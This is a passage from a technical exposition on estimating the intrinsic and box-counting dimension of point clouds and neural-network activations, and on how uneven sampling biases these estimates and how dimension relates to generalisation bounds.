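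Binnie and colleagues object that this derivation assumes the same power law holds up to the diameter of the set, which is generally not true. The objection doesn't apply to a ceiling based on the ratio of the two fitted scales, because C(ε) can never exceed 1, but this ceiling allows larger estimates when the fitted range is short.

Datseris and colleagues tested correlation dimension on Lorenz-96, a simplified atmospheric model whose dimension one can calculate from its equations. With eight variables, the calculated dimension is 6.91. A sample of 500 points gave estimates between 5.57 and 5.94, while 10,000 points gave an interval of 5.51 to 7.46, which includes the calculated value. With 32 variables, the calculated dimension is 27.68. A sample of 100,000 points gave a clear straight line on the log-log plot, but its slope was too low, and the line covered a change in scale of only about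 a factor of 2.7. A straight line on the plot is therefore not enough to show that an estimate is right.

### Comparing nearest neighbours

Many results on activations use the TwoNN estimator, which computes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ for each point instead of fitting a slope across scales. Here r₁ and r₂ are the distances from the point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

Suppose the points have uniform density out to the second neighbour. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the d-dimensional ball of radius r₂. For μ to exceed some value x, it must lie in the smaller ball of radius r₂/x, which has a fraction x^(−d) of the volume. So the share of points with μ greater than x should be x^(−d). If F(x) is the observed share of points with a ratio of at most x, then

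d = −log(1 − F(x)) / log x.

The method sorts the observed ratios, plots −log(1 − F) against log μ, and fits a line through the origin. The slope is the estimated dimension d. Users often discard the largest ratios before fitting because they are noisy.

A related estimator, maximum likelihood estimation (MLE), uses a point's k nearest neighbours. It averages log(r_k/r_j) over the nearest k − 1 of them and takes the reciprocal. GRIDE generalises TwoNN to more distant pairs of neighbours.

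These methods lack the ceiling that box counting has, so a modest sample can produce a large estimate. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, applied MLE, TwoNN and GRIDE to 28 open-weight language models. They recorded each layer's activation at the last token of multiple-choice questions. The estimates mostly ranged from 5 to 37, in layers with 768 to 4,096 units. They describe such estimates as noisy.

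Box counting could not confirm the upper end of that range. At a slope of 37, halving the box size even once multiplies the number of occupied boxes by 2³⁷, which requires at least 137 billion points. Estimating the correlation dimension would require at least 2³⁷ pairs, or about 524,000 points.

TwoNN can return 37 from far fewer points because it assumes that density is uniform around each point, but in high dimensions the neighbours are not close. If 10,000 points are spread evenly through a 37-dimensional ball, half of the TwoNN ratios are below 1.019, and a smaller ball must have 78% of the full radius to contain one point on average. An estimate of 37 therefore describes the arrangement of the points at nearly the scale of the whole set. Halving the distance to the neighbours would require 2³⁷ times as many points, so no experiment can check whether the same dimension holds at much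 smaller scales.

### Growing a spanning tree

A spanning tree joins all the points with straight edges and contains no closed loops. The minimum spanning tree is the one with the smallest total length. One can build it by taking pairs of points from closest to farthest and adding an edge whenever it connects two separate pieces. Its edge lengths also appear in persistent homology, a method that tracks how the pieces of a shape merge and its holes disappear as the shape thickens. Some papers therefore call the resulting estimate the persistent homology dimension.

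If n points are spread evenly over a d-dimensional set, neighbouring points are about n^(−1/d) apart. The tree has n − 1 edges of roughly that length. Let E_α be the sum of the edge lengths, each raised to a power α. Then E_α grows like n × n^(−α/d), or n^(1−α/d).

Birdal and colleagues use this to estimate d. Their algorithm draws random subsets of increasing size from the sample, builds a tree on each, and fits the slope m of log E_α against log n. Since m = 1 − α/d, the estimate is

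d = α / (1 − m).

With α = 1, E_α is the total length of the tree. For random points in a square, it grows like √n, so the slope m is 1/2 and the estimate is 2. But α has to be smaller than the dimension. For points from the Cantor set, the tree joins neighbouring points along a line, so its total length never exceeds 1. With α = 1, m is therefore close to zero and the estimate is about 1 instead of the correct 0.631.

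This method has no plateau because it varies the sample size instead of the box size. But when the dimension is high, a larger sample extends the range of scales very little. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 points shortens the typical edge by about 68% in two dimensions but by only 6% in 37 dimensions.

Small errors in the slope also cause large errors in the estimate when the dimension is high, as Binnie and colleagues point out. With α = 1, a dimension of 37 corresponds to a slope of 0.973. A fitted slope that is 0.01 too high gives an estimate of 59, and one that is 0.01 too low gives 27. A slope that is 0.03 too high gives a negative dimension.

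The main theoretical reason to use spanning trees is a theorem by Kozma, Lotker and Stupp. For any bounded set, a single upper bound on E_α holds for all its finite subsets when α is large, but no such bound exists when α is small. The theorem states that the value of α separating these two cases equals the set's upper box dimension.

For example, the tree on the first n of the points 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on consists of the gaps between neighbours, and the k-th gap is about 1/k². E_α is therefore roughly the sum of k^(−2α), which stays bounded as n grows exactly when α is above 1/2. The critical value is 1/2, which is the box-counting dimension found earlier.

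An experiment, however, uses one random sample rather than every finite subset, and the sample may miss the subsets that make E_α large. Suppose the point 1/k is drawn with probability 2⁻ᵏ. A million draws then contain only about 20 distinct points, and E_α grows more slowly than any power of n. The slope therefore tends to zero and the estimate tends to α, which for α = 1/4 gives 1/4 instead of 1/2.

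As the size n of a random sample grows, the estimate can settle below the upper box dimension but not above it. Birdal and colleagues describe their fitted value as an upper bound on the dimension, but the inequality they prove makes it a lower bound, which is how Binnie and colleagues present it.

Even the lower bound holds only in the limit of infinite sample size, because the inequality contains an unknown constant that can distort the slope in a finite sample. Birdal and colleagues tested their method on 100 to 1,500 points from simulated random paths in 128-dimensional space, whose true dimensions lay between 1 and 2. Their estimates were closer to the true values than TwoNN's, but slightly too high.

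The estimate converges to the true dimension D if the points cover the set evenly enough and α is below D. The evenness condition, called Ahlfors regularity, is that the probability of every small ball of radius r centred on a point of the set lies between two fixed positive multiples of r^D. A smooth manifold satisfies this condition if the density on it stays between two positive bounds, but strongly uneven sampling can violate it.

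### Tests on fractals and chaotic systems

Jaquette and Schweinhart compared grid counting, correlation dimension and spanning trees on samples of up to a million points. Their test sets included the Sierpinski triangle, which is made by cutting the middle quarter out of a triangle, then out of each remaining triangle, and so on. It consists of three half-size copies of itself, so its dimension is log 3 / log 2, or about 1.585. They also tested chaotic attractors, which are the sets, often fractal, that chaotic systems settle into. The table gives some of their average estimates from a million points.

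| Set | Exact dimension | Box counting | Correlation | Spanning tree (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierpinski triangle | 1.585 | 1.586 | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| Cantor set × segment | 1.631 | 1.618 | 1.633 | 1.623 |
| Menger sponge | 2.727 | 2.703 | 2.716 | 2.706 |
| Lorenz attractor | unknown | > 1.90 | 2.04 | 2.05 |
| Rulkov attractor | unknown | 1.52 | 1.01 | 1.87 |
| Mackey–Glass attractor | unknown | > 2.45 | 3.04 | 3.70 |

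On samples of 200,000 or more points from the Sierpinski triangle, box counting came within 0.002 of the true dimension only for very specific scaling ranges, although the log-log plot looked straight over a much wider range. The ranges that worked also changed unpredictably with the sample size and the set. The other two methods always came within 0.002 for samples this large. With spanning trees, one simple rule for fitting the line worked on every example.

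The results for attractors were worse. In theory, the upper box dimension is at least as large as the other two dimensions, but most of the box-counting estimates were lower than the spanning-tree estimates. Jaquette and Schweinhart doubt that box counting had converged on any of the attractors, even with a million points. Although the Mackey–Glass data lay in a space of only eight dimensions, the automatic procedure for choosing the range failed, and they had to choose it by hand. Earlier work based on the system's equations had estimated the dimension of that attractor at 3.58.

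They also tried the methods on the underground locations of 74,929 Californian earthquakes. Box counting gave 0.91 between 5 and 10 kilometres and 1.22 between 20 and 50 kilometres, while correlation dimension gave 1.66 and the spanning tree 1.76.

Neither the standard error of the fitted line nor the spread between repeated samples showed how far these estimates were from the true dimension. A narrow error bar around a box-counting slope mostly means that the points on the plot lie close to a line.

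### Tests in higher dimensions

Those test sets all have dimensions of about 4 or less. The benchmark by Binnie and colleagues includes sets with up to 70 dimensions in spaces with up to 96 axes, sampled with 625 to 5,000 points. It tests estimators including TwoNN, GRIDE, MLE, correlation dimension and spanning trees, but not grid counting or packing.

For sets with fewer than six dimensions, TwoNN, GRIDE and spanning trees were often accurate with 625 or 1,250 points. MLE and local PCA needed 2,500 to 5,000 points for comparable results. Local PCA counts the directions in which a point's neighbours vary substantially.

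Above six dimensions, most of the survey's estimates were too low, and adding points reduced the error only slowly. This is partly because most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface, so most points lack neighbours on one side. In a 37-dimensional ball, for example, 98% of the volume is in the outer tenth of the radius. Raising every estimate would not fix the problem, because the survey often found overestimates on sets of rotation matrices, which have no boundary. No method performed satisfactorily on curved or unevenly sampled sets with more than six dimensions.

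Random noise tends to raise estimates because it pushes points off the set in every direction. In the survey's tests, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 substantially changed some estimates when the space had many more axes than the set had dimensions. Correlation dimension was the most resistant to noise of the methods tested. A few extreme outliers had little effect on most methods.

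Datseris and colleagues included a box-based method in their noise tests, although it weights boxes by how many points they hold instead of counting the occupied ones. They added 5% noise to an attractor of dimension 1.9 in three-dimensional space. The slope for correlation dimension rose to about 3, the dimension of the noise, at all but the largest scales. The box-based slope stayed between 1.9 and 3. When they rounded the data to two decimal places, the correlation estimate became too low, while the box-based one did not change. That could be an advantage for activations stored at low precision, if the sample is large enough for box counting.

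Curvature makes it harder to choose how many neighbours to use. A small neighbourhood on a curved surface is nearly flat, but noise can dominate the distances within it. On a torus, the two-dimensional surface of a ring, larger neighbourhoods led local PCA to assign three dimensions to points on the inner side. MLE, which uses only distances, made fewer such errors as the neighbourhoods grew.

The estimate can depend as much on the choice of settings as on the data. Binnie and colleagues ran local PCA on 5,000 points from a six-dimensional surface in 36-dimensional space, using eight different rules for deciding which directions to count, and got estimates from 5.3 to 11.1. Two of the rules have a threshold that defaults to 0.05 in a standard software package. At that setting, one gave 11.1 and the other 5.9. Either rule can give exactly 6 with a different threshold, but choosing that threshold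 requires already knowing the true dimension. When the true dimension is unknown, as with a network's activations, they recommend reporting results from several estimators and a range of settings.

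## How does uneven sampling density distort the estimate?

Box-counting dimension is defined by counting each box that contains any part of the support once, whether half of all inputs land there or one in a billion. But an estimate can include only the boxes that the sampled points reach, and a sample misses most of the boxes with very low probability. Density can therefore have a large effect on the estimate, even though it plays no part in the definition.

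### The expected number of occupied boxes

Suppose a box has probability p. One random point misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent points all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The expected number of occupied boxes is therefore

Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ],

where pᵢ is the probability of box i and the sum runs over all boxes of side ε that meet the support. Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman (2007), in *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes*, treat this as the same problem as counting the species in a sample of n specimens. A box with p well above 1/n contributes almost 1 to the sum. A box with p well below 1/n contributes about np, which is close to 0.

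If all b boxes are equally likely, the sum becomes b[1 − (1 − 1/b)ⁿ]. Koo and Ju (2026), in *Finite-size occupancy scaling of apparent fractal dimensions in stochastic trajectories*, credit this formula to Kenkel (2013) and derive the slope of the log-log plot from it. With an average of t points per box, the slope is the true dimension multiplied by 1 − t/(eᵗ − 1). The slope is only 42% of the true dimension at one point per box and reaches 95% at about 4.5 points per box.

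Uneven density can leave too few points in sparse regions even when dense regions have plenty. Suppose 99% of the probability is spread evenly along a line segment of length 1, and the other 1% evenly over a separate unit square. The support has dimension 2, because the square does. In a sample of 10,000 points, about 9,900 fall on the segment and 100 in the square.

At ε = 0.1, the sampled points occupy all 10 boxes on the curve and, on average, about 63 of the 100 boxes in the square, each of which has probability 0.0001. The expected count is about 73.2. At ε = 0.01, the points still occupy all 100 boxes on the curve, but on average only about 99.5 of the 10,000 in the square. The expected count is now about 199.5, so the slope is log(199.5/73.2) / log 10, or about 0.44. Counting every box that contains part of the curve or the square would give 110 and 10,100, and a slope of 1.96.

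| Points in sample | Expected count at ε = 0.1 | Expected count at ε = 0.01 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 110 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 73 | 200 | 0.44 |
| 100,000 | 110 | 1,052 | 0.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 110 | 6,421 | 1.77 |
| 10,000,000 | 110 | 10,100 | 1.96 |

The slope first falls and then rises as the sample grows. With 100,000 points it is 0.98, so the set could easily be mistaken for a simple curve. Uneven density accounts for much of the error. If half of the 10,000 points fell in the square, the expected box counts would be 110 and about 4,035, and the slope would be 1.56.

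*On the Fractal Dimension of the Duffing Attractor* (Tarnopolski, 2013) reports how the box-counting estimate for a driven oscillator's fractal pattern converges as points are added. The estimate was 1.25 with 160 points, 1.39 with 15,916 and 1.43 with 286,478. Correlation dimension was already 1.36 with 1,592 points and settled near 1.38. Tarnopolski expected the two methods to behave differently because correlation dimension takes the local density of points into account and box counting does not. Some of the slow rise would also occur on an evenly sampled set, since any finite sample leaves some boxes empty.

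### Weighting boxes by their probability

Correlation dimension belongs to a family named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi, in which a number q sets how much the dense boxes matter:

D_q = lim (1/(q − 1)) × log(Σ pᵢ^q) / log ε, as ε goes to 0.

At q = 0, every box with positive probability contributes 1, so the sum is the number of boxes and D₀ is the box-counting dimension. At q = 2, the sum is the probability that two random points fall in the same box, and D₂ is the correlation dimension. At q = 1, the formula gives 0/0, but its limit is the entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ divided by log(1/ε), and D₁ is the information dimension. D_q never increases with q, as Datseris and colleagues note in their review.

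| Dimension | q | Question it answers | Value for the curve and square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box-counting | 0 | How fast does the number of distinguishable activations grow, counting rare and common ones alike? | 2 |
| Information | 1 | How many extra bits does it take, on average, to specify a random activation each time ε halves? | 1.01 |
| Correlation | 2 | How fast does the chance that two random activations share a box fall? | 1 |

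These dimensions can also differ on a single connected set. For example, a distribution on a segment can put 90% of its probability in the left half and 10% in the right half, then divide the probability of each half in the same way, and so on forever. Every piece keeps some probability, so the support is the whole segment and its box-counting dimension is 1. Hidaka and Kashyap's formula for the pointwise dimension of such distributions gives 0.469 at almost every point. The information dimension is also 0.469, and the correlation dimension is 0.286. If we cut the segment into 1,024 equal intervals, a sample of 10,000 points occupies about 277 of them on average. An evenly distributed sample of that size would occupy practically all of them.

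Datseris and colleagues estimated the family of dimensions for two fractals. They sampled points almost evenly on the Koch snowflake, and the estimates were the same for every q. On the Hénon map, a chaotic system that visits some regions far more often than others, the estimates fell as q rose. When the team used distances between points with q = 3 or 4, the plots for the Hénon map also had two straight sections with different slopes. The team found no account of this in the literature.

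### Mixtures of different dimensions

Hidaka and Kashyap object that correlation dimension ignores the higher-dimensional part of a mixture, a flaw they call "dimension blindness". Suppose a distribution has two separate parts with dimensions α₁ < α₂. The chance that two random points lie within ε of each other is roughly a constant times ε^α₁ plus another constant times ε^α₂. As ε shrinks, the first term dominates, so the correlation dimension of the mixture is α₁, even if the second part holds most of the probability.

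In one test, a third of the probability lay on a Cantor set of dimension 0.631 and two thirds on a set of dimension 1.262. The true correlation dimension is 0.631, and 10,000 points gave an estimate of 0.741. A reader could not tell from either number that most of the points lie on a set of dimension 1.262.

Box-counting dimension has the opposite limitation. It always equals the dimension of the highest-dimensional part, however little probability that part holds. In the earlier example, it would still be 2 if the square held a billionth of the probability.

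Hidaka and Kashyap propose estimating the pointwise dimension instead, which can take a different value at each point. For the curve and square, it is 1 with probability 0.99 and 2 with probability 0.01. Their method groups points with similar nearest-neighbour distances and estimates a dimension for each group. They tried it on 10,000 points from a mixture of three fractals:

| Part | True share | Estimated share | True dimension | Estimated dimension |
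|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.143 | 0.140 | 0.631 | 0.629 |
| Second | 0.286 | 0.280 | 3.155 | 3.212 |
| Third | 0.571 | 0.580 | 6.309 | 6.381 |

It did less well on four fractals whose dimensions were closer together, between 0.63 and 2.52. It found the right number of groups but assigned many points to the wrong group, and its average dimension was 1.45 instead of 1.58.

TwoNN also estimates the pointwise dimension. It uses the ratio of the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. Packing the points more tightly shortens both distances by the same factor, so the overall density cancels. The density only has to stay nearly constant from each point to its second neighbour. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) uses the smallest possible neighbourhood partly for this reason. Its theory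 covers locally uniform density, and it relies on numerical tests for curved or uneven data.

TwoNN still combines the ratios from all points into one number, so collecting more points from one part of a shape can change the estimate even though the shape stays the same. On a d-dimensional part, the average of log μ is 1/d. A common version of the method averages log μ over the whole sample and takes the reciprocal. With 99% of the points on the curve and 1% in the square, this gives 1 / (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5), or about 1.005. With half the points in the square, it gives about 1.33.

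### Which activations enter the sample

Sampling is very uneven in natural text. In a random sample of 10,000 tokens, a common word can supply hundreds of activations, while a word that makes up one in a million tokens has only a 1% chance of appearing.

Osman and colleagues' experiments on nouns show how much this can matter for nearest-neighbour estimators. GRIDE starts to compare different nouns once k reaches the number of passages per noun. With N passages, this happens at n = N/k nouns. For 10,000 passages, that is 625 nouns at k = 16 and about 20 at k = 512. The change occurred where the formula predicted in all eight language models tested with GRIDE, which ranged from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Maximum likelihood estimation gave the same pattern in Qwen3-8B.

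Near the transition, the estimates also rose to a sharp second peak in the last layers. Osman and colleagues attribute this peak to the estimator's choice of neighbours rather than to a change in how the model represents language. In early and middle layers, nearly all of an activation's closest neighbours shared its noun. In the last layers, that share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the most varied samples, so the estimator began to compare different words.

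Image classes raise the same problem because, as Schulte and Rügamer note, they can differ in dimension. Suppose one class had dimension 10 and another dimension 20, and each point's neighbours came from its own class. The version of TwoNN that averages log μ would give about 10.5 if 90% of the images came from the first class, and about 18.2 if 90% came from the second.

The choice of token positions also affects the shape of the recorded cloud, so two studies of similar models can record quite different shapes. Schulte and Rügamer recorded the activation at the last token of each of 10,000 separate prompts. They measured how closely the activations pointed in the same direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average stayed around 0.2 across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They contrast this with Viswanathan and colleagues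 (2025), who compared tokens within the same prompt and found that the similarity rose through the layers of a Llama model.

Neighbouring tokens also share most of their context, so their activations are not independent. Ten thousand tokens from ten articles may cover far fewer boxes than as many tokens from separate articles, and the occupancy formula would then overstate the box count. The usual TwoNN fit also treats the distance ratios as independent, according to *The Intrinsic Dimension of Neural Network Ensembles*.

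Researchers who study chaotic systems face a similar difficulty, since successive states lie close together only because little time has passed. Datseris and colleagues ignore pairs of points recorded within a set number of time steps of each other, called the Theiler window, when they estimate correlation dimension. One could likewise ignore pairs of tokens within a set distance of each other in the same passage, though Datseris and colleagues did not test this on text. Taking one token per passage is simpler when there are enough passages.

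Finally, activations often vary much more in some directions than in others. For example, a rectangle of length 1 and width 0.01 needs 10 boxes of side 0.1, 100 of side 0.01 and 10,000 of side 0.001. The slope is 1 for boxes larger than the rectangle's width and 2 for smaller boxes. By the rule of 4.5 points per box, measuring the second dimension at ε = 0.001 would take about 45,000 evenly spread points.

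Schulte and Rügamer found signs that estimates for real models depend on this kind of imbalance. In three language models, the GRIDE estimates rose and fell across layers much like an entropy that measures how evenly variance is spread over linear directions. This similarity does not prove that the spread of variance causes the estimates, but a lower estimate may reflect variance concentrated in fewer directions, with no change in the number of directions present.

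Rescaling can also alter the estimate. Datseris and colleagues scale every coordinate to a standard deviation of 1 before estimating the dimension. This cannot change the true dimension if every coordinate varies, but it would turn a thin rectangle into a square, making its second dimension detectable at much larger box sizes. With activations, it could also magnify units that carry mostly noise.

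### Checking an estimate

Facco and colleagues suggest repeating TwoNN on random subsamples of different sizes and looking for a range of sizes where the estimate stays level. The same test works for box counting, and the estimates in the table for the curve and square would clearly fail it. But the estimate can also stay level when the full sample has no points from some region. If the square had a probability of one in a million, 99% of samples of 10,000 points would contain no points from it, and all their subsamples would give an estimate near 1.

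Jaquette and Schweinhart's rule for choosing box sizes has a similar problem. The rule selects the smallest box size at which the count has stopped growing as points are added. In the original example, at ε = 0.01, the next 50 points have about a 60% chance of occupying no new box, although 99% of the square's boxes are still empty.

Koo and Ju used simulated random walks, whose paths have dimension 2, to test the common advice to fit the line where the slope varies least. Steadier slopes tended to go with larger errors (a correlation of −0.68), because the slope is steadiest on the plateau, where it is near zero. They also fitted the equal-probability formula to the whole curve of counts to correct the bias, which cut the typical error from 0.21 to 0.12. They expect this correction to fail on sets where the scaling differs from place to place, which is where uneven density distorts the estimate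 most.

Reweighting can help when the sample contains too much of one kind of input. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, weight each input by its probability in the intended distribution divided by its probability in the sample. They apply the weights to the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal directions of the activations. This ratio equals D if D directions have equal variance and the others have none, so it measures linear spread rather than box-counting dimension.

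The participation ratio is also biased by sample size. Chun and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the reciprocal of the measured value is roughly 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ, where P is the number of inputs, Q is the number of units and γ is the true value. With 48 inputs, 4,096 units and a true value of 100, the measured value would be about 32. They tested a corrected version on the last layer of a Llama 3 model, using up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages, and the corrected value stayed nearly constant as they removed sentences.

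The same weights would work for correlation dimension, with each pair of points counting in proportion to the product of its two weights. They don't affect box counting, because a box counts once regardless of its points' weights, and a box that the sample missed has no points to weight. The only remedy is to collect more of the rare inputs. For example, moving half of the 10,000 points into the square raised the slope from 0.44 to 1.56.

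Comparing several estimators can expose uneven density, because they respond to it differently. On a very large sample from the curve and square, box counting would approach 2, while correlation dimension and TwoNN would stay near 1. Agreement is weaker evidence of even density, since several methods can miss the same rare region.

It also helps to publish the counts N(ε) themselves, with the sample size and the number of boxes that contain exactly one point. The number of single-point boxes divided by the sample size is the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next point will land in an empty box. In the example, at ε = 0.01, about 99 boxes contain a single point, which correctly implies a probability of about 1%. Even so, those 99 boxes are half of all the occupied ones, so the count is still far from complete.

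## Why would dimension have anything to do with generalisation?

The basic argument is that new inputs usually lie close to training examples if the training set is large enough, and dimension determines how large it must be. If the right answer varies smoothly with the input, a network that is correct on the training examples should then be nearly correct on new ones.

### Nearby examples

Suppose N(ε) balls of radius ε cover a set, and we draw n training points from it at random. If a new point lands in a ball that already holds a training point, the two are at most 2ε apart. The remaining risk is that the new point lands in an empty ball. For a ball with probability p, the chance that it contains the new point but no training point is p(1 − p)ⁿ, which never exceeds 1/(en), where e is about 2.718. Adding this up over all the balls, the chance of landing in an empty one is at most

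N(ε) / (en).

With 1,000 balls and 100,000 training points, that is at most 0.37%, however unevenly the probability is spread.

In a d-dimensional set, N(ε) grows like ε^(−d). With n training points, the typical distance from a new point to the nearest training point therefore shrinks like n^(−1/d), as the spacing between neighbours did in the spanning-tree method. Halving this distance takes 4 times as many training points in two dimensions and about a million times as many in twenty.

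If the true function and the learned function are both smooth and agree at a training point, they stay close near that point. A function is Lipschitz with constant K if moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most Kr. If the true function has constant K₁, the learned one has constant K₂, and they agree on every training point, then they differ by at most (K₁ + K₂)r at a distance r from a training point. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) uses this argument to prove that the test loss with n training points falls at least as fast as n^(−1/d) when the data are spread uniformly over a d-dimensional manifold and the loss is also Lipschitz.

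Low dimension helps only if the true function is also smooth. If the training labels are random, a large network may still fit them all, but there is no smooth true function to recover, so its test error will be no better than chance.

### A rate for noisy data

Nakada and Imaizumi (2019), in *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, proved a more precise result that uses Minkowski dimension directly. Each input x is a list of D numbers between 0 and 1, and its label is f(x) plus Gaussian noise. The function f has smoothness β, which roughly means that its derivatives up to order β are bounded. Suppose the support of the inputs has upper Minkowski dimension below d. A network of suitable size that minimises the squared error on n examples then has, with high probability, a squared error on new inputs of at most

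C n^(−2β/(2β+d)) (1 + log n)²

for large enough n. The error here is the distance from the true function, so it excludes the noise in the labels.

The exponent comes from balancing two errors. About γ^(−d) boxes of side γ cover the support, and the network can approximate a separate polynomial in each. The polynomials differ from f by about γ^β, which gives a squared error of about γ^(2β). Smaller boxes reduce this error but mean fitting more polynomials to the same noisy data, which adds an error of about γ^(−d)/n. The two errors are equal when γ = n^(−1/(2β+d)), and each is then about n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

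For β = 2 the exponent is 4/(4 + d). The table ignores the logarithm.

| Dimension d | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 4 times as much |
| 13 | 0.24 | 19 times |
| 16 | 0.20 | 32 times |
| 37 | 0.10 | about 1,200 times |
| 784 | 0.005 | about 2 × 10⁵⁹ times |

The last row takes the dimension to be 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, and requires more data than anyone could ever collect. Nakada and Imaizumi estimated the intrinsic dimension of MNIST at 13 with a maximum likelihood method and 37 with local PCA. Both are far below 784, but the choice of estimator alone changes the predicted data requirement from 19 times to about 1,200 times.

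They also proved that no method can beat this rate on every problem with the same d and β. This is a worst-case result, and many problems of the same dimension are easier.

In the simulations, the inputs lay on spheres of 4, 16, 64 or 100 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. The error was lower on the lower-dimensional spheres, and it fell faster as the sample size grew for 4 and 16 dimensions than for 64 and 100.

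A test on MNIST gave a much weaker effect. The error fell with an exponent of 0.20 on the original images and 0.16 with 100-dimensional noise added. If we choose β so that the formula gives 0.20 at 13 dimensions, it gives only about 0.03 at 113, so it could not have predicted the measured exponent. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives an upper bound for large samples, and the noise was probably too faint to resolve with 100 to 500 images.

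The constant C is another obstacle. In *Deep Nonparametric Regression on Approximate Manifolds*, Jiao, Shen and colleagues (2021) point out that such constants can matter a great deal when the number of coordinates, D, is large, and prove bounds that depend less strongly on D. In Nakada and Imaizumi's theorem, the allowance for the network's size includes a factor of D^d, which is about 4 × 10³⁷ for D = 784 pixels and d = 13 dimensions.

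This theorem is about the inputs, not the activations. If a layer is Lipschitz with constant K, it maps a ball of radius ε into a ball of radius Kε, so a cover of the inputs gives a cover of the activations with the same number of balls. The box-counting dimension of the activations therefore cannot be higher than that of the inputs, but it can be much lower.

The theorem could apply to activations if we froze the early layers and trained new final layers on fresh data, but the labels would have to depend smoothly on the activations. This condition can fail even when the dimension is low. For example, if a layer sends every image to the same point, its activations have dimension zero, and no final layers trained on them can distinguish cats from dogs.

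### A bound for activations

Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, derive a bound that uses the dimension of activations, which they call embeddings. They use the Wasserstein distance to compare a layer's activations on a finite sample with its full distribution of activations. This distance is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, where work is the probability moved times the distance it moves.

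If moving an activation by a distance r changes the loss by at most Kr, then the average losses under the two distributions differ by at most K times the Wasserstein distance. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, supply the other ingredient, which is that this distance shrinks at a rate close to n^(−1/d). Leaving out smaller terms, the bound for a given layer is

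gap ≤ K (C n^(−1/d) + B/√n) + label term.

Here d is the dimension of the layer's activations, B depends on the diameter of the cloud, and K combines the sensitivities (Lipschitz constants) of the later layers and of the best possible predictor from this layer's activations. The label term measures how much uncertainty about the label remains once the activation is known, and it doesn't shrink as n grows.

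The d in this bound is the upper Wasserstein dimension, which is closely related to box-counting dimension. It is defined by covering the distribution with small balls, which may leave out a small share of the probability as long as that share goes to zero with the size of the balls. Its definition makes it at least 2, but otherwise it is never higher than the box-counting dimension of the support.

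The theorem has a serious limitation as an explanation of generalisation, because it applies to a fixed model and a sample that played no part in training it. Dimension isn't needed in that case. If losses lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with 95% probability, the average loss on 10,000 fresh examples understates the true loss by at most about 0.012, whatever the dimension of the activations. With the same number of examples and d = 20, the theorem's factor n^(−1/d) alone is 0.63.

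The hard question is why the loss on the training examples is close to the loss on new ones, even though the weights were fitted to the training examples. The theorem doesn't solve this problem, though Yu and colleagues recognise it when they measure activations on held-out data, because activations on training data would break the assumption of independence.

Their experiments test the link between dimension and performance more directly. All of them estimate dimension with nearest-neighbour methods, mainly maximum likelihood estimation, and none uses box counting.

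The first experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, trained on MNIST with compressed layers of 16 to 512 units. At a fixed sample size, the logarithm of the Wasserstein distance rose roughly linearly with the estimated dimension. With the layer fixed, the distance fell roughly as a power of the sample size, which matches the theory well. The match is less clear for dimension, because the logarithm of n^(−1/d) flattens as d grows. If the rise stayed linear, other differences between the layers, such as the size of the cloud, must have contributed.

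The second experiment compared five ResNet image classifiers, with 18 to 152 layers, on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets. Yu and colleagues estimated a dimension for each class in each network, which gave 50 points for CIFAR-10 and 500 for CIFAR-100. Classes with higher-dimensional final-layer activations had larger generalisation gaps. Pooling these points mixes differences between networks with differences between easy and hard classes. The paper also describes the gap inconsistently. The main text defines it from training and test losses, but the appendix mentions validation and test losses, which should be equal on average for any fixed model because both sets are held out.

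Yu and colleagues found that the correlation became stronger as the estimator used more neighbours. On CIFAR-10 they used between 100 and 500 neighbours, with only 500 images per class, so the most predictive setting measured the layout of nearly the whole class. They conclude that global dimension predicts generalisation better than local dimension, but the theory is about the limit of small scales.

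Lower dimension also went with better performance in ten pretrained ConvNeXt image models and twelve language models. Performance was measured by test accuracy instead of the generalisation gap because the training losses were not available.

In the most informative experiment, Yu and colleagues deliberately changed the dimension by narrowing the third layer of a six-layer network from 100 units to 10. The estimated dimension of its activations fell, but the generalisation gap did not fall consistently. An upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant rose, particularly at the narrowest widths. This fits the formula, in which a larger K can cancel the benefit of a smaller d. It also means that forcing the dimension down is not a reliable way to improve a network.

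### Covering the gradients

Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, address the harder case, where the labels used for training also determine the weights. They ask how much a network's predictions would change if one training label were replaced. If the predictions would change little, the network cannot have fitted the noise in individual labels too closely.

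One bound uses the gradient of the trained network's output with respect to its weights, taken at each training input. This gradient is a vector with one number per weight, which measures how strongly a small change in that weight would affect the prediction. The gradients determine an effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the fitted predictions can respond to noise. If the average training loss stays bounded, the expected generalisation gap is at most of order √(effective dimension / n), where n is the number of training inputs.

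A covering number controls the effective dimension. Let C(ε) be the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover the gradient vectors, and let λ be the strength of the penalty on large weights during training. Then

effective dimension ≤ γ⁻² × min over ε of [C(ε) + ε²/λ],

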